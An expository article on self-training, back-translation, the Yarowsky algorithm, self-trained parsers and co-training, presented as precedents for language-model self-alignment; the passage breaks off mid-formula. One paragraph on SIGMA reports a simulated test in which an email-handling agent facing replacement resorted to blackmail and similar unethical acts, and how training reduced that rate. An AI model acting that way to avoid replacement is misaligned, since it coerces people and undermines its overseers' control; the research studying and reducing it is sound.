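# Self-Training and Back-Translation as Precedents for Language Model Self-Alignment

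## Learning from few labels and much unlabelled text

Self-training is a machine-learning method in which a model produces some of the training examples for itself or its successor. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a little human-labelled data with a lot of unlabelled data. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, at first to detect patterns in noisy signals and later to classify documents and parse sentences. Researchers began using back-translation, a closely related method, in neural machine translation in 2015. Developers of large language models now do much the same thing when they have a model write its own exercises or grade its own answers, then train it on the results. Researchers in those earlier fields learned a good deal about when this works and when it only makes a model more confident in its mistakes. Their remedies (filters, added noise, tags on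 synthetic examples, some human data kept in the mix) reappear in the newer work, sometimes under other names.

### Labels, teachers and students

A labelled example is an input paired with the output that a person considers right for it, such as a web page with its category or a German sentence with its English translation. An unlabelled example is the input alone. *Self-Training*, a survey of self-training methods for classification by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), uses *m* for the number of labelled pairs (*x*, *y*) and *u* for the number of unlabelled inputs *x*. Usually *m* is far smaller than *u*.

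Training on a pair (*x*, *y*) means giving the model *x*, comparing its prediction with *y*, and adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that *y* becomes more likely next time. The model learns to produce *y*, so a mistake in *y* trains it to make that mistake. It only has to respond to *x*, so a mistake there does much less harm, and occasionally helps by training the model to give a sound output for a flawed input.

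Labels are scarce because people have to make them. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used 37,232 occurrences of ten ambiguous English words, such as "plant" and "bass", whose meanings had taken three years to tag by hand. The web widened the gap between the amounts of labelled and unlabelled text. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) classified university web pages, which people had to label by hand, while a crawler could easily gather unlabelled pages from the hundreds of millions online.

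Labels for language models are even more expensive. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that one mathematics corpus took about 800,000 human judgements on single steps of solutions, and that one open collection of instructions and answers drew on more than 13,000 volunteers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that money would not fix: once a model is about as good as the people who grade it, their grades may no longer give it much useful information.

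The usual argument for learning from unlabelled examples relies on the smoothness assumption, which is that inputs close together in a densely populated region probably share a label. Unlabelled examples then show where the dense regions are, and a classifier can draw its boundary through the gaps between them. Amini and colleagues point out that unlabelled data don't help the learner when the layout of the inputs has no connection with the labels.

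Self-training turns this hope into a loop, and He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, describe it in terms of a teacher and a student:

1. Train a model, the teacher, on the labelled pairs.
2. Have it predict an output for each unlabelled input.
3. Keep some or all of these predictions.
4. Train a student on the kept pairs together with the labelled ones, make the student the next teacher, and repeat.

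A pseudo-label is a prediction used as a training target in this way. The seed data is the human-made set that starts the process. The teacher and student may be two separate models or the same model in consecutive rounds.

In the classification setting the student tries to make the following quantity small:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(h(x),y)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)} \ell(h(x),\tilde y)$$

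*h* is the student, ℓ measures its error on one example, *ỹ* is a pseudo-label, *n* is the number of pseudo-labelled examples, and γ sets how much they count. (Amini and colleagues add a penalty on large parameters.) When γ is zero, this is ordinary supervised learning. The second sum treats *ỹ* exactly as the first treats *y*, so the formula does not account for the teacher's mistakes. Any protection against wrong pseudo-labels has to come from the third step of the loop, the choice of γ, or a change to how the student trains.

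### Models that write text

A translation model trains on sentences paired with their translations. It translates a sentence by generating one word at a time, each based on the source sentence and the words already generated. Researchers call the sentence pairs parallel data, and text in one language without translations monolingual data. Even for well-supplied languages, there is far more monolingual data than parallel data. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million English–German sentence pairs, compared with 160 million monolingual sentences in German and 118 million in English.

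Most experiments on translation report a score called BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU is easy to compute but rather crude. A correct translation scores badly if its wording differs from the reference, and the score also depends on how the text is prepared. One of Sennrich and colleagues' systems scored 22.7 on a test set when they compared ordinary text, and 23.8 when they first split the same text into separate words and punctuation marks. A one-point difference may well be real within a single careful comparison, but between two papers it can be due to scoring methods alone.

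A pretrained language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. The text supplies the targets, so nobody has to label anything. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, but much less about how to respond to a request (given a question, it may continue with more questions). The usual next step is instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of an instruction and a good response. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues computed the training error on the response alone, so again one side of the pair serves only as input and the other as the target.

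A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so sampling from it repeatedly can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the question is how many minutes there are in a week, and five samples end in 10,080, 10,080, 1,440, 10,080 and 10,800. The most frequent answer, 10,080, is the majority vote, and it is called a majority-vote label when used as a pseudo-label. Here the label is correct, but if the model usually gave the number of minutes in a day instead, the label would be 1,440, which is wrong.

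Self-alignment means training a language model to behave as its developers want, using mainly data, feedback or judgements from the model itself. The desired behaviour may be following instructions, refusing to help with a crime, or not flattering the user. Self-alignment uses the same loop, but good behaviour is harder to check than a word's meaning or a sum.

### Three questions to ask of any method

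Three questions distinguish the methods well: which side of the training pair a machine generated, what determines which pairs are used for training, and where the model gets information it did not already have.

Take a system for translating German into English. A person has translated "Der Zug hat Verspätung" as "The train is late". More pairs can come about with only one side written by a person:

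| How the pair arises | Input | Output | Machine-made side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person translates the German | Der Zug hat Verspätung. | The train is late. | neither |
| Forward translation: the model translates a real German sentence | Der Zug hat Verspätung. | The train has delay. | output |
| Back-translation: a reverse model translates a real English sentence | Der Zug ist spät. | The train is late. | input |

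Forward translation is self-training applied to translation. In this example, it trains the student to produce "The train has delay", which no English speaker would write. With back-translation, the clumsy sentence is the German input, and the student still learns to produce real English.

Either method can use every pair or keep only those to which the model gives a high probability. Filtering removes errors to which the model gives a low probability, but it may well keep "The train has delay", because a model tends to give a high probability to mistakes it makes habitually.

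It is less clear where the new information comes from. He and colleagues were surprised that forward translation helped in their English-to-German experiments, because the model itself had generated all the German text in the added pairs and "no new information seems to be injected". For back-translation, they identified the reverse model's knowledge and the real target-language sentences as likely sources.

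The same analysis applies to a question and its answer. Suppose a person writes "How many minutes are there in a week?" and the model answers "10,080". The output is machine-generated, a majority vote can select it, and the model learns at most to give more reliably an answer it could already give sometimes. Now suppose a web page contains the sentence "A week has 10,080 minutes" and the model writes a question that the sentence would answer well. The input is machine-generated, and the fact in the output may be new to the model. Li and colleagues used this method, called instruction backtranslation, then had the model rate its own pairs and kept those with high ratings.

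A language model can also write both the question and the answer. Human information then has to come from outside the pair, for instance from a list of topics, a set of written rules, or a program that checks the arithmetic. Sick and colleagues similarly observe that, across the progression of recent training methods, external supervision is "relocated rather than removed". Some methods need worked solutions, others only the final answers, and others a stronger model to imitate. This is a good reason to be wary of claims that a method needs no human data, and to check where human data enters it.

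### From Scudder to the self-training of 2026

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, gave an early analysis of the idea, using a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges to the best possible detector. When it learns by "using its own output instead of a teacher", it does not converge to the best detector, but in any practical case it performs almost as well. Both parts of that result still roughly describe the field.

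In 1995 Yarowsky used self-training to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, starting from a few seed words for each meaning. In 1998 Blum and Mitchell published co-training, in which two learners see different features of the same example and label data for each other. They started with 12 labelled web pages. In 2015 Sennrich and colleagues used back-translation to train neural translation models on monolingual text, pairing real target sentences with synthetic source sentences. Inspired by this work, Li and colleagues started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and responses in 2023 and had a model write instructions for 502,000 passages of web text.

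Another line of work on language models stayed closer to Scudder's machine, with the model generating only the outputs. Sick and colleagues recount that methods from 2022 and 2024 had a model solve problems and kept the solutions that agreed with a known answer. A 2023 method replaced the known answer with agreement among the model's own samples. By 2025 researchers were using majority votes as the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and in 2026 others used the model's own confidence instead. All of these methods still needed a set of problems compiled by people.

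Sick and colleagues' own method, from October 2026, also does away with supplied problems. People provide only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question with a proposed answer, and discards the pair unless it reaches the same answer again in a fresh context and after rewording the question. It also discards questions that the student already answers the same way every time, since the student has little left to learn from them. The teacher is a running average of the student's past versions and, unlike the student, is given the proposed answer. A small model, Gemma 4 E2B, gained 10.2 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects.

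Self-alignment has moved in the same direction. In *SIGMA* (2026), Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues gave a model a written description of desired behaviour (a Model Spec) and short guidance on domains and threats. The model wrote ethical dilemmas and criteria for marking responses, judged its own responses, and trained on the ones it preferred. Most of the human contribution was in the Model Spec, and the model produced the preference pairs without human input. In a simulated test where an email-handling agent is about to be replaced, the average rate of unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

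Yang and colleagues' survey of self-improvement lists 30 methods just for generating synthetic training data, all but one from 2023 or later. They define self-improvement more broadly than self-training, to include any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if a stronger model or an outside checker takes part. In several of the listed methods, one model writes text for another to learn from. Self-Instruct is closer to pure self-training. A pretrained model generated more than 52,000 instructions from 175 seed tasks, and training on them raised its score on a test of instruction following by 33 percentage points. The survey also cites a 2026 experiment in which language models of several sizes trained repeatedly on text they had generated, with little engineering around the process. None improved at predicting text or at other tasks, and Yang and colleagues take this as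 a sign that successful self-training often depends on how carefully people design the generation and filtering.

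## Self-training and the Yarowsky algorithm

A designer of a self-training loop (train, label, select, retrain) can keep a pseudo-label in the training set permanently, or have each new model label the example again and drop the pseudo-label if the model is no longer confident in it. The choice matters because the earliest pseudo-labels come from the weakest model.

*Bootstrapping via Graph Propagation* (Whitney and Sarkar, 2012) credits self-training to Scudder, whose 1965 machine learned from its own output. In 1991, Marti Hearst applied the idea to ambiguous nouns by training a program on hand-labelled sentences, running it on new text, and adding the sentences it had labelled most confidently to the training set. According to Yarowsky, Hearst described this procedure in only two sentences and did not develop it further. Yarowsky's 1995 algorithm needed no hand-labelled sentences and could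 revise nearly everything it had learned.

### Learning the meanings of "plant"

The algorithm relies on two regularities of English. First, nearby words usually show which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. In "plant life", for example, "plant" almost certainly means a living thing. Yarowsky calls such a pairing a collocation, meaning only that the words occur near each other. An adjacent content word, such as a noun or verb, indicates a single meaning more than 97% of the time. Second, a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document. In a hand-labelled sample of ten words, a word that occurred more than once in a document had that document's majority meaning 99.8% of the time.

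Yarowsky's collection of text contains 7,538 unlabelled uses of "plant". The algorithm has to sort them by whether the word means a living plant or a factory.

1. A person picks one telltale word for each meaning, "life" and "manufacturing". The algorithm labels 82 uses as living plants because "life" occurs with them, and 106 as factories because "manufacturing" does. The other 7,350 uses, or 98%, form what Yarowsky calls the residual.
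2. From the 188 labelled uses, the algorithm builds a decision list, which is a list of rules that each link a collocation to a meaning, with the most reliable rule at the top.
3. It applies the list to all the uses and keeps the labels whose probability is above a threshold.
4. It builds a new list from the uses that now have labels, and repeats the process until the residual stops changing.

The position of a rule depends on its log-likelihood ratio:

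$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{living}\mid\text{collocation})}{\Pr(\text{factory}\mid\text{collocation})}$$

A value far above zero indicates a living plant, and a value far below zero indicates a factory. The algorithm ranks rules by the size of the value, ignoring its sign. Many collocations occur with only one meaning in the labelled uses, which would put a zero in the ratio, so Yarowsky smooths the probability estimates to keep them above zero.

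The seeds, "plant life" (8.10) and "manufacturing plant" (7.58), have the highest scores in the first list. Lower-ranked clues were not supplied by anyone. "Animal" a few words away indicates a living plant (6.27), as does "plant species" (3.52), while "employee" indicates a factory (4.39). These rules label uses that contain neither seed word, and the new uses provide more collocations. In the final list, "plant growth" has replaced the seeds at the top.

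Suppose the algorithm is processing the phrase "the loss of animal and plant species through extinction". The highest rule that matches is "plant species", so the algorithm assigns "plant" the sense of a living thing. Any lower rule that also matches, such as one for "animal", has no effect. Yarowsky preferred to use only the best clue because clues often occur together, and adding up their scores could count the same evidence several times.

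By this stage the score of "plant species" has risen from 3.52 to 9.02. If the logarithms are natural, the odds have risen from about 34 to 1 to about 8,300 to 1. The algorithm itself assigned nearly all the labels behind the second figure, so those odds partly measure its own consistency. This did no harm for "plant", because the labels were mostly right.

### Results on twelve words

Yarowsky tested the method on twelve words with two meanings each, using a 460-million-word collection of news articles, scientific abstracts, novels and speech transcripts. The table gives the percentage of uses each method labelled correctly.

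| Method | Average of 12 words | "plant" | "sake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the commoner meaning | 63.9 | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Two seed words | 90.6 | 97.1 | 59.6 |
| Seeds from dictionary definitions | 94.8 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Seeds from a list that a person checked | 95.5 | 97.6 | 96.1 |
| Dictionary seeds, document rule applied at the end | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.1 |
| Dictionary seeds, document rule applied every round | 96.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
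| Supervised learning, no document rule | 96.1 | 97.7 | 96.3 |

The document rule relies on a word's tendency to keep one meaning throughout a document. With this rule, the algorithm averages 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for a supervised system that did not use it. Without the rule, the best self-trained average is 95.5%, so hand-labelled examples had a slight advantage when neither system used it. But they took far more work to produce. To get the 95.5%, a person only had to go through 30 to 60 frequent neighbours of each word and decide which meaning each neighbour indicated, which typically took less than two minutes.

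The loop can go badly wrong, as it did with "sake", which can mean either benefit or a Japanese drink. Starting from two seed words, the algorithm got 59.6% of uses right, while always choosing the more common meaning would have scored 82.8%. Dictionary seeds, which are words that appear much more often in the entry for a meaning than in the dictionary as a whole, raised accuracy to 95.8%. This one word accounts for about three of the 4.2 percentage points between the two kinds of seed in average accuracy.

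Yarowsky's explanation is that a single word cannot represent a complicated concept. This seems plausible for "sake" in the sense of benefit, since people do things for the sake of peace, their children or an argument, and these topics share no vocabulary. Whatever the exact cause, the learning procedure and the unlabelled text were the same for both kinds of seed. More unlabelled text would not obviously have helped, because the algorithm could not detect that its starting point was poor.

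### How the algorithm undoes its mistakes

An example stays in the training set only while its probability remains above the threshold. Suppose a dictionary definition supplies "water" as a seed for living plants, and the algorithm therefore labels some water-treatment plants as living. As it learns other signs of a factory, it finds "water" near both kinds of plant, and the score of "water" falls. The treatment plants return to the residual, and a later round can label them as factories. Yarowsky reports that the algorithm typically corrects errors caused by a misleading word in a definition. If a meaning has several seeds and one fits the other meaning better, the final list may even use that seed as a sign of the other meaning.

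This depends on most uses having several clues, so that the good ones can correct for a bad one. It fails when a bad clue becomes strong enough to outrank the rest, and Yarowsky admits that some strong collocations "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". The algorithm counters this in two ways. Once the labels have settled, it widens the window of text around each use, which adds new clues. It also changes the threshold at random, so that doubtful examples move in and out of the training set. Yarowsky compares this to simulated annealing, a search technique that uses random disturbances to escape a poor solution.

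The document rule adds a different kind of evidence, the labels given to other uses of the word in the same document. In one document, the algorithm had labelled two uses of "plant" as living but had no label for a third, in a phrase about "bacterial and plant cells". The rule extended the living label to the third use, and "cell" could then serve as a clue in other documents. In another document, three uses had the living label and a fourth, in a passage about "plant parts", had the factory label. The rule changed the fourth label to living. When the uses in a document are seriously split between the two senses, the version that applies the rule in every round returns all of them to the residual.

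Applying this rule in every round gave 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% when Yarowsky applied it only after training. The small difference suggests that it is better to correct labels during training, before they have as much time to produce wrong rules. About half of all uses are the only one in their document, so the rule cannot help with them. Yarowsky did not test a version with permanent labels, so we cannot directly measure how much withdrawing labels contributes. Yarowsky also did not try the document rule with the two-word seeds, so it is unknown whether the rule would have corrected the early errors for "sake".

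The practical lesson is still a good one: a pseudo-label should be revocable, preferably on evidence other than the rule that produced it. A threshold alone cannot provide that evidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. (The same problem affects the thresholds that researchers later used with neural networks.)

### What the loop optimises

The experiments showed that the algorithm worked, but not what it was moving towards. Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, answered this for several modified versions. Some of them reduce the following quantity in every round:

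$$H=-\sum_{x}\sum_{j}\phi_x(j)\,\log \pi_x(j)$$

Here *x* runs over all the examples and *j* over the possible labels. π<sub>*x*</sub>(*j*) is the probability the model gives to label *j* for example *x*. φ<sub>*x*</sub> describes the current labelling of *x*. If *x* has a label, φ<sub>*x*</sub> is 1 for that label and 0 for the others. If *x* has no label, φ<sub>*x*</sub> is spread evenly over the labels, so with two labels each gets one half.

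An unlabelled use of "plant" for which the model gives each meaning a probability of 0.5 adds log 2, or about 0.69, to *H*. If training raises the probability of the factory meaning to 0.6 and the algorithm labels the use as a factory, the use adds −log 0.6, or about 0.51. If later rounds raise the probability to 0.99, it adds only about 0.01.

*H* falls in this way whether or not the use really refers to a factory. The formula measures how well the model's predictions agree with the current labels, and only the seed labels come from outside, so Abney keeps them fixed. A proof that *H* falls therefore shows that the predictions and labels settle into agreement. It does not guarantee accuracy, since a bad start could well lead to a low *H* too.

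The proof covers the two halves of a round in turn. In the labelling half, the algorithm gives each example the label that is most probable under the model, which is also the label that adds least to *H*. Retraining then moves the model's predictions closer to the current labels, which lowers *H* again. Retraining can raise *H* for examples that are still unlabelled, but labelling them immediately afterwards lowers it by more. *H* keeps falling until it reaches a critical point, where its slope is zero.

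Abney had to change the algorithm to get this result. He removed the adjustable threshold because an arbitrary one can prevent the algorithm from reaching a minimum of *H*. The modified version therefore labels every example unless the model rates all labels equally likely, and it can later change a label but never withdraw it. Abney also replaced the method of building the decision list, because there was no proof that the original method brought predictions closer to the labels.

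Versions closer to the original reduce a different quantity, *K*, which is an upper bound on *H*. *K* reaches zero only if every example has a label and each of its clues alone predicts that label with certainty. This fits Yarowsky's explanation that the algorithm succeeds because language is redundant and most uses of a word come with several clues. It also connects the algorithm with co-training, which seeks agreement between two separate sets of features. Abney's argument applies to agreement between any features, without dividing them into two independent sets.

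Haffari and Sarkar's *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm* (2007) extended the analysis by showing that some of Abney's algorithms optimise an objective based on another measure of the distance between probabilities. In 2012, however, Whitney and Sarkar wrote that it was unclear whether any of the analysed versions performed as well as the original. They proposed a new algorithm with a well-defined objective and reported that it matched the original's performance.

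Collins and Singer introduced a "cautious" version of the algorithm in 1999. At first it keeps only a few rules for each label, choosing the most frequent of those above the threshold, and it allows a few more in each round. In Whitney and Sarkar's experiments, the limit started at five rules per label and rose by five each round. Errors from the early, less reliable rules are less likely to spread this way than when everything is labelled at once.

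### Why parsing was harder

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence: which words form phrases and how those phrases fit together. For example, "with the garden" describes the house in "They sold the house with the garden", while "with regret" describes the selling in "They sold the house with regret". The output is a tree of such decisions, so a single pseudo-label can contain many mistakes.

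In *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, Charniak (1997) trained a parser on about a million words of hand-parsed *Wall Street Journal* text. He then had it parse another 30 million words, treated its most probable parses as correct, and added their statistics to the original ones. On sentences of up to 40 words, the average of precision (the share of the parser's phrases that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct phrases it finds) rose from 86.95% to 87.45%. About 0.1 points of this gain came from an unrelated change to the parser. *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2008) later described the experiment as bringing no improvement, although it brought a small one.

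Researchers at a 2002 Johns Hopkins University workshop had no more success. They ran many rounds of self-training but parsed only about 30 new sentences in each, and found no significant gain. The general view was that self-training did not work for parsing, presumably because the new parser amplified the old one's errors.

*Effective Self-Training for Parsing* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) reported a different result with a two-stage parser. The first stage lists the 50 parses to which it assigns the highest probability. The second, called a reranker, picks one of these parses using about 1.3 million features, many of which the first stage cannot use. Both stages learned from the same 40,000 hand-parsed sentences.

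The team ran this system on unlabelled articles from the *Los Angeles Times* and made two sets of pseudo-labels, one from the first stage's top-ranked parse of each sentence and one from the reranker's. They then retrained the first stage on each set plus the hand-parsed data, and tested it without the reranker. The scores below are F-scores, which combine precision and recall into one number.

| Sentences added | First stage's favourites | Reranker's choices |
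|---|---|---|
| none | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| 50,000 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| 250,000 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| 2,000,000 | not tested | 91.0 |

The comparison is clean because only the choice of parse differed. Training the parser on the parses it ranked highest itself gave no improvement, even with a million of them, but 50,000 parses chosen by the reranker produced more than half of the eventual gain.

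For the final system, McClosky and colleagues added 1.75 million machine-parsed sentences and gave each hand-parsed sentence five times as much weight. Heavier weights on the hand-parsed data had led to higher scores in their development tests. On the standard test set, the first stage improved from 89.7 to 91.0 and the full system from 91.3 to 92.1. The second gain shows that the first stage had not merely absorbed information the reranker already captured. If it had, adding the reranker back should have brought no further improvement.

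They could not say why the method worked, and wrote that they would "reserve final judgement". The new parser was no better on sentences with unfamiliar words, where people had expected improvement, although it had seen far more words in training. It improved most on sentences of 20 to 40 words and on those with conjunctions such as "and", which are notoriously hard to parse.

Two years later, McClosky and colleagues tested several possible explanations, including that self-training starts to work once a parser is accurate enough to produce good labels. They trained the system on a tenth of the hand-parsed data, which lowered the first-stage parser's F-score to 85.8. Self-training on the parses it ranked highest raised this to 87.7, or to 88.4 when the reranker chose the parses. The weaker parser therefore improved by training on its own parses even though the stronger one had not, which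 rules out a simple accuracy threshold. The result also shows that a reranker is not always necessary, though it helps.

Another possible explanation was that the original parser's model was good enough to find the better parses, but its search took shortcuts and missed them. When the researchers added the missed parses to its list, the full system's score rose from 91.5 to 91.7, while self-training raised it to 92.0. Better searching could therefore explain only part of the improvement.

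The best predictor of whether self-training helped with a sentence was the number of new word pairs it contained. The unlabelled articles contained about 4.8 million pairs of adjacent words that were missing from the hand-parsed data. Self-training tended to help with sentences that contained two or more of these pairs, and to slightly harm those with fewer. It seems that the parser could often learn a new pair from a sentence whose other parts were familiar, and then recognise it elsewhere. This is one way unlabelled text can supply information even though the model produces the labels. But it explains only part of the gain, since the researchers obtained about 30% of it when they transferred just the statistics about which words govern which others.

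McClosky and colleagues suspected that the reranker helped because it considered aspects of a sentence that the first stage ignored. To test this, they repeated the experiment with restricted rerankers. The final score was 90.4 with only features similar to those of the first stage, 91.1 with only the other features, and 91.3 with the full reranker. The test is not quite conclusive, because each restricted reranker also chose the final parses in the evaluation, so the lower score may partly reflect poor choices there. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that a parser with plenty of labelled data learns little from its own top-ranked parses. McClosky and colleagues compare the arrangement to co-training, with the parser and the reranker as two different but overlapping views of the same sentence.

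## Co-training with two views of the same example

In co-training, two learners label data for each other. The method relies on the learners using different features, as McClosky and colleagues' parser and reranker did. Blum and Mitchell gave the learners different features by splitting the description of each example into two parts, one for each learner.

In co-training, a view is a set of features that one learner uses without access to the rest. For a web page, one view is the words on the page, and another is the words in links to it from other pages. In Blum and Mitchell's example, the phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it is a faculty member's home page, and so does a link to it that reads "my advisor".

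### The two assumptions

Write an example as a pair (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), with one entry for each view, and let *y* be its correct label. The first assumption is that each view is sufficient for the label, so that there is a rule for each view that always gives the right answer:

$$f_1(x_1)=f_2(x_2)=y$$

The learners don't know these rules at the start. The second assumption is that the views are conditionally independent given the label:

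$$\Pr(x_1\mid x_2,\,y)=\Pr(x_1\mid y)$$

This assumption means that once you know a page is a course home page, the links to it give you no more information about the words on it. The two views are still strongly related overall, because both depend on the label. The assumption probably doesn't hold here, even though different people write the page and the links. Links to a database course probably contain the word "database", and so does the page, so the links reveal more about the page's words than the label alone does.

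Sufficiency alone can let one human label determine the classes of many pages. Suppose pages A and B have the same link text, and pages B and C have the same words. If a person labels A as a course page, B must be one too because it shares A's link text, and C must be one because it shares B's words. Blum and Mitchell analyse an idealised case with *N* possible page texts and *N* possible link texts, half of each belonging to each class. There are about *N*²/2 possible combinations of page text and link text, but about *N* log *N* unlabelled pages are enough to connect all the texts into two groups, one for each class. One label per group then determines the rest. If the two views are always identical, no chains like A–B–C form, and the unlabelled pages may not help.

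### The web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell used 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities. The task was to pick out the course home pages, which made up 22% of the total. They set aside 263 pages for testing, drew 12 at random as seed data (three course pages and nine others), and treated the remaining 776 as unlabelled. Both learners were naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each word as a separate piece of evidence. The procedure was as follows:

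1. Train one classifier on the page words and one on the link words of the labelled pages.
2. Have each classifier examine a pool of 75 unlabelled pages, and select the one it most confidently labels as a course page and the three it most confidently labels as something else.
3. Add the selected pages, with these pseudo-labels, to the labelled set that both classifiers use.
4. Refill the pool with eight random pages and repeat, for 30 rounds in all.

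By the end, the training set contained the 12 human labels and up to 240 pseudo-labels. The table shows the percentage of test pages that each classifier got wrong, averaged over five random splits of the data. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the other two.

| Training | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
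| Co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

Co-training halved the page classifier's error but barely helped the link classifier, which got about two more test pages right. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to support an accurate rule. If so, co-training worked even though the link view was not really sufficient.

Results were better with the small pool than when the classifiers could choose from all the unlabelled pages, presumably because the pool forced them to pick more typical examples. Blum and Mitchell chose one course page for every three others to match the proportions in the data, and the longer version of their paper reports that performance was sensitive to this setting. The experiment covers only one task. It shows that unlabelled pages helped, but not how much of the help came from having two views, because it has no comparison with a single classifier that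 labels pages for itself.

### Why independence matters

Suppose that, of 200 unlabelled pages, 80 are course pages and 120 are not. The link classifier labels 100 pages as "course", including all 80 course pages and 20 that are not. The page classifier then trains on these labels.

Of the 120 non-course pages, 24 belong to research seminars and contain the word "seminar", and six others contain "homework". Of the course pages, 48 contain "homework" and none contain "seminar". The two rows of the table below have the same number of wrong labels and differ only in where those labels are.

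| Where the 20 mistakes fall | "homework": labelled course / other | "seminar": labelled course / other |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion across all non-course pages | 49 / 5 | 4 / 20 |
| Only on seminar pages | 48 / 6 | 20 / 4 |

In the first row, "seminar" is still five times as common among the pages labelled "other", so the page classifier learns to treat the word as evidence against a course page. It can then correct the link classifier's mistakes on seminar pages. In the second row, the link classifier regularly mistakes seminar pages for course pages, so the page classifier learns that "seminar" indicates a course page. It will repeat the mistake on new pages, with more confidence as the pseudo-labels accumulate.

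Conditional independence guarantees the first situation, apart from chance variation. Mistakes in the link view then have no connection with any particular word on the page, and look like random noise to the page classifier. Let α be the share of course pages that the link classifier misses and β the share of other pages that it wrongly labels as courses. Blum and Mitchell prove that the second learner can still learn from such labels as long as

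$$\alpha+\beta<1$$

provided that its class of rules is learnable from labels with ordinary random noise. Here α is 0 and β is 20/120, so the sum is about 0.17. Labels assigned by tossing a coin would give a sum of 1 and carry no information. Anything noticeably better than that is enough, so under independence a weak first learner and plenty of unlabelled data can produce a second learner of any desired accuracy.

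This conclusion is so strong that Blum and Mitchell took it as a reason to doubt the independence assumption. If independence holds exactly, which is rare in real data, only four ways of labelling the examples make the two views agree: the correct way, the correct way with the labels swapped, everything positive, and everything negative. A slight hint is then enough to find the right one.

### Self-training, ensembles and copies

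Unlike self-training, co-training gives a learner labels from another learner that has different information. Blum and Mitchell's version combines the two, because both classifiers add their pseudo-labels to a shared training set, so each also trains on its own labels. The Yarowsky algorithm is close to co-training if the document containing a word counts as one view and the neighbouring words as the other.

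An ensemble combines the predictions of several learners, usually by voting or averaging, and the learners don't have to train each other. In the web-page experiment, combining the classifiers trained on 12 pages lowered the error from 12.4% for the better classifier alone to 11.1%. When the classifiers were co-trained first, their combined error was 5.0%, so most of the improvement came from training on the unlabelled pages.

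Two identical copies of a model make the same predictions with the same confidence when given the same input, so training them on each other's labels is just self-training with twice the compute. Copies that started from different random settings differ somewhat. For data that do not divide into two views, researchers have built variants of co-training that rely on such differences or on two different learning algorithms. These variants can help only where the learners' mistakes differ.

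### Weaker assumptions

Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, made a comparison that the original experiment lacked. They found that methods that use a natural, independent split of the features performed better than methods that ignore it. Many datasets have no obvious split like that between a page and its links, but they found that an artificial split may still beat using none. It is hard to know in advance whether an artificial split will work, because independence given the label can only be checked directly on labelled examples, and people turn to co-training when they have few of those.

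Blum and Mitchell themselves relaxed the first assumption. Even the best rules for the two views may sometimes disagree, for instance when a link is misleading. Let *p*<sub>11</sub> be the probability that both rules give a positive label, *p*<sub>00</sub> that both give a negative one, and *p*<sub>10</sub> and *p*<sub>01</sub> that they disagree in one direction or the other. If the views are otherwise independent, the noisy labels remain usable as long as

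$$p_{11}\,p_{00}>p_{10}\,p_{01}$$

by a noticeable margin. This means only that the rules agree more often than chance would produce. With 20% of examples positive on both views, 70% negative on both and 5% in each kind of disagreement, the left side is 0.14 and the right side 0.0025.

None of this tells a practitioner how accurate a trained pair of learners is. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, showed how to estimate this from unlabelled data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee that error is low with high probability.) Their reasoning is that if two views are independent given the label, the only thing that can make the learners agree beyond chance is information about the label. Each learner may also abstain when it has no firm opinion. For a given label, let *d* be the rate at which the first learner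 gives a different answer when the second one chooses that label and the first does not abstain. With so much unlabelled data that sampling error is negligible, and *d* below one half for every label, the first learner's error rate on examples of that class, among those it labels, satisfies

$$\text{error}\le\frac{d}{1-2d}$$

A disagreement rate of 5% thus limits the error to about 5.6%. This guarantee fails if both learners swap "course" and "other", because they still agree perfectly. Unlabelled data cannot reveal the swap, so it takes a few human labels to establish which group is which.

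Agreement is misleading without independence. Two copies of one model never disagree, so *d* is 0 and the bound would put their error at 0, however bad the model is. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Consider only the positive examples, and let *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> be the events that the first and second learners are confident about an example. The data are ε-expanding if, for every possible pair of confident sets,

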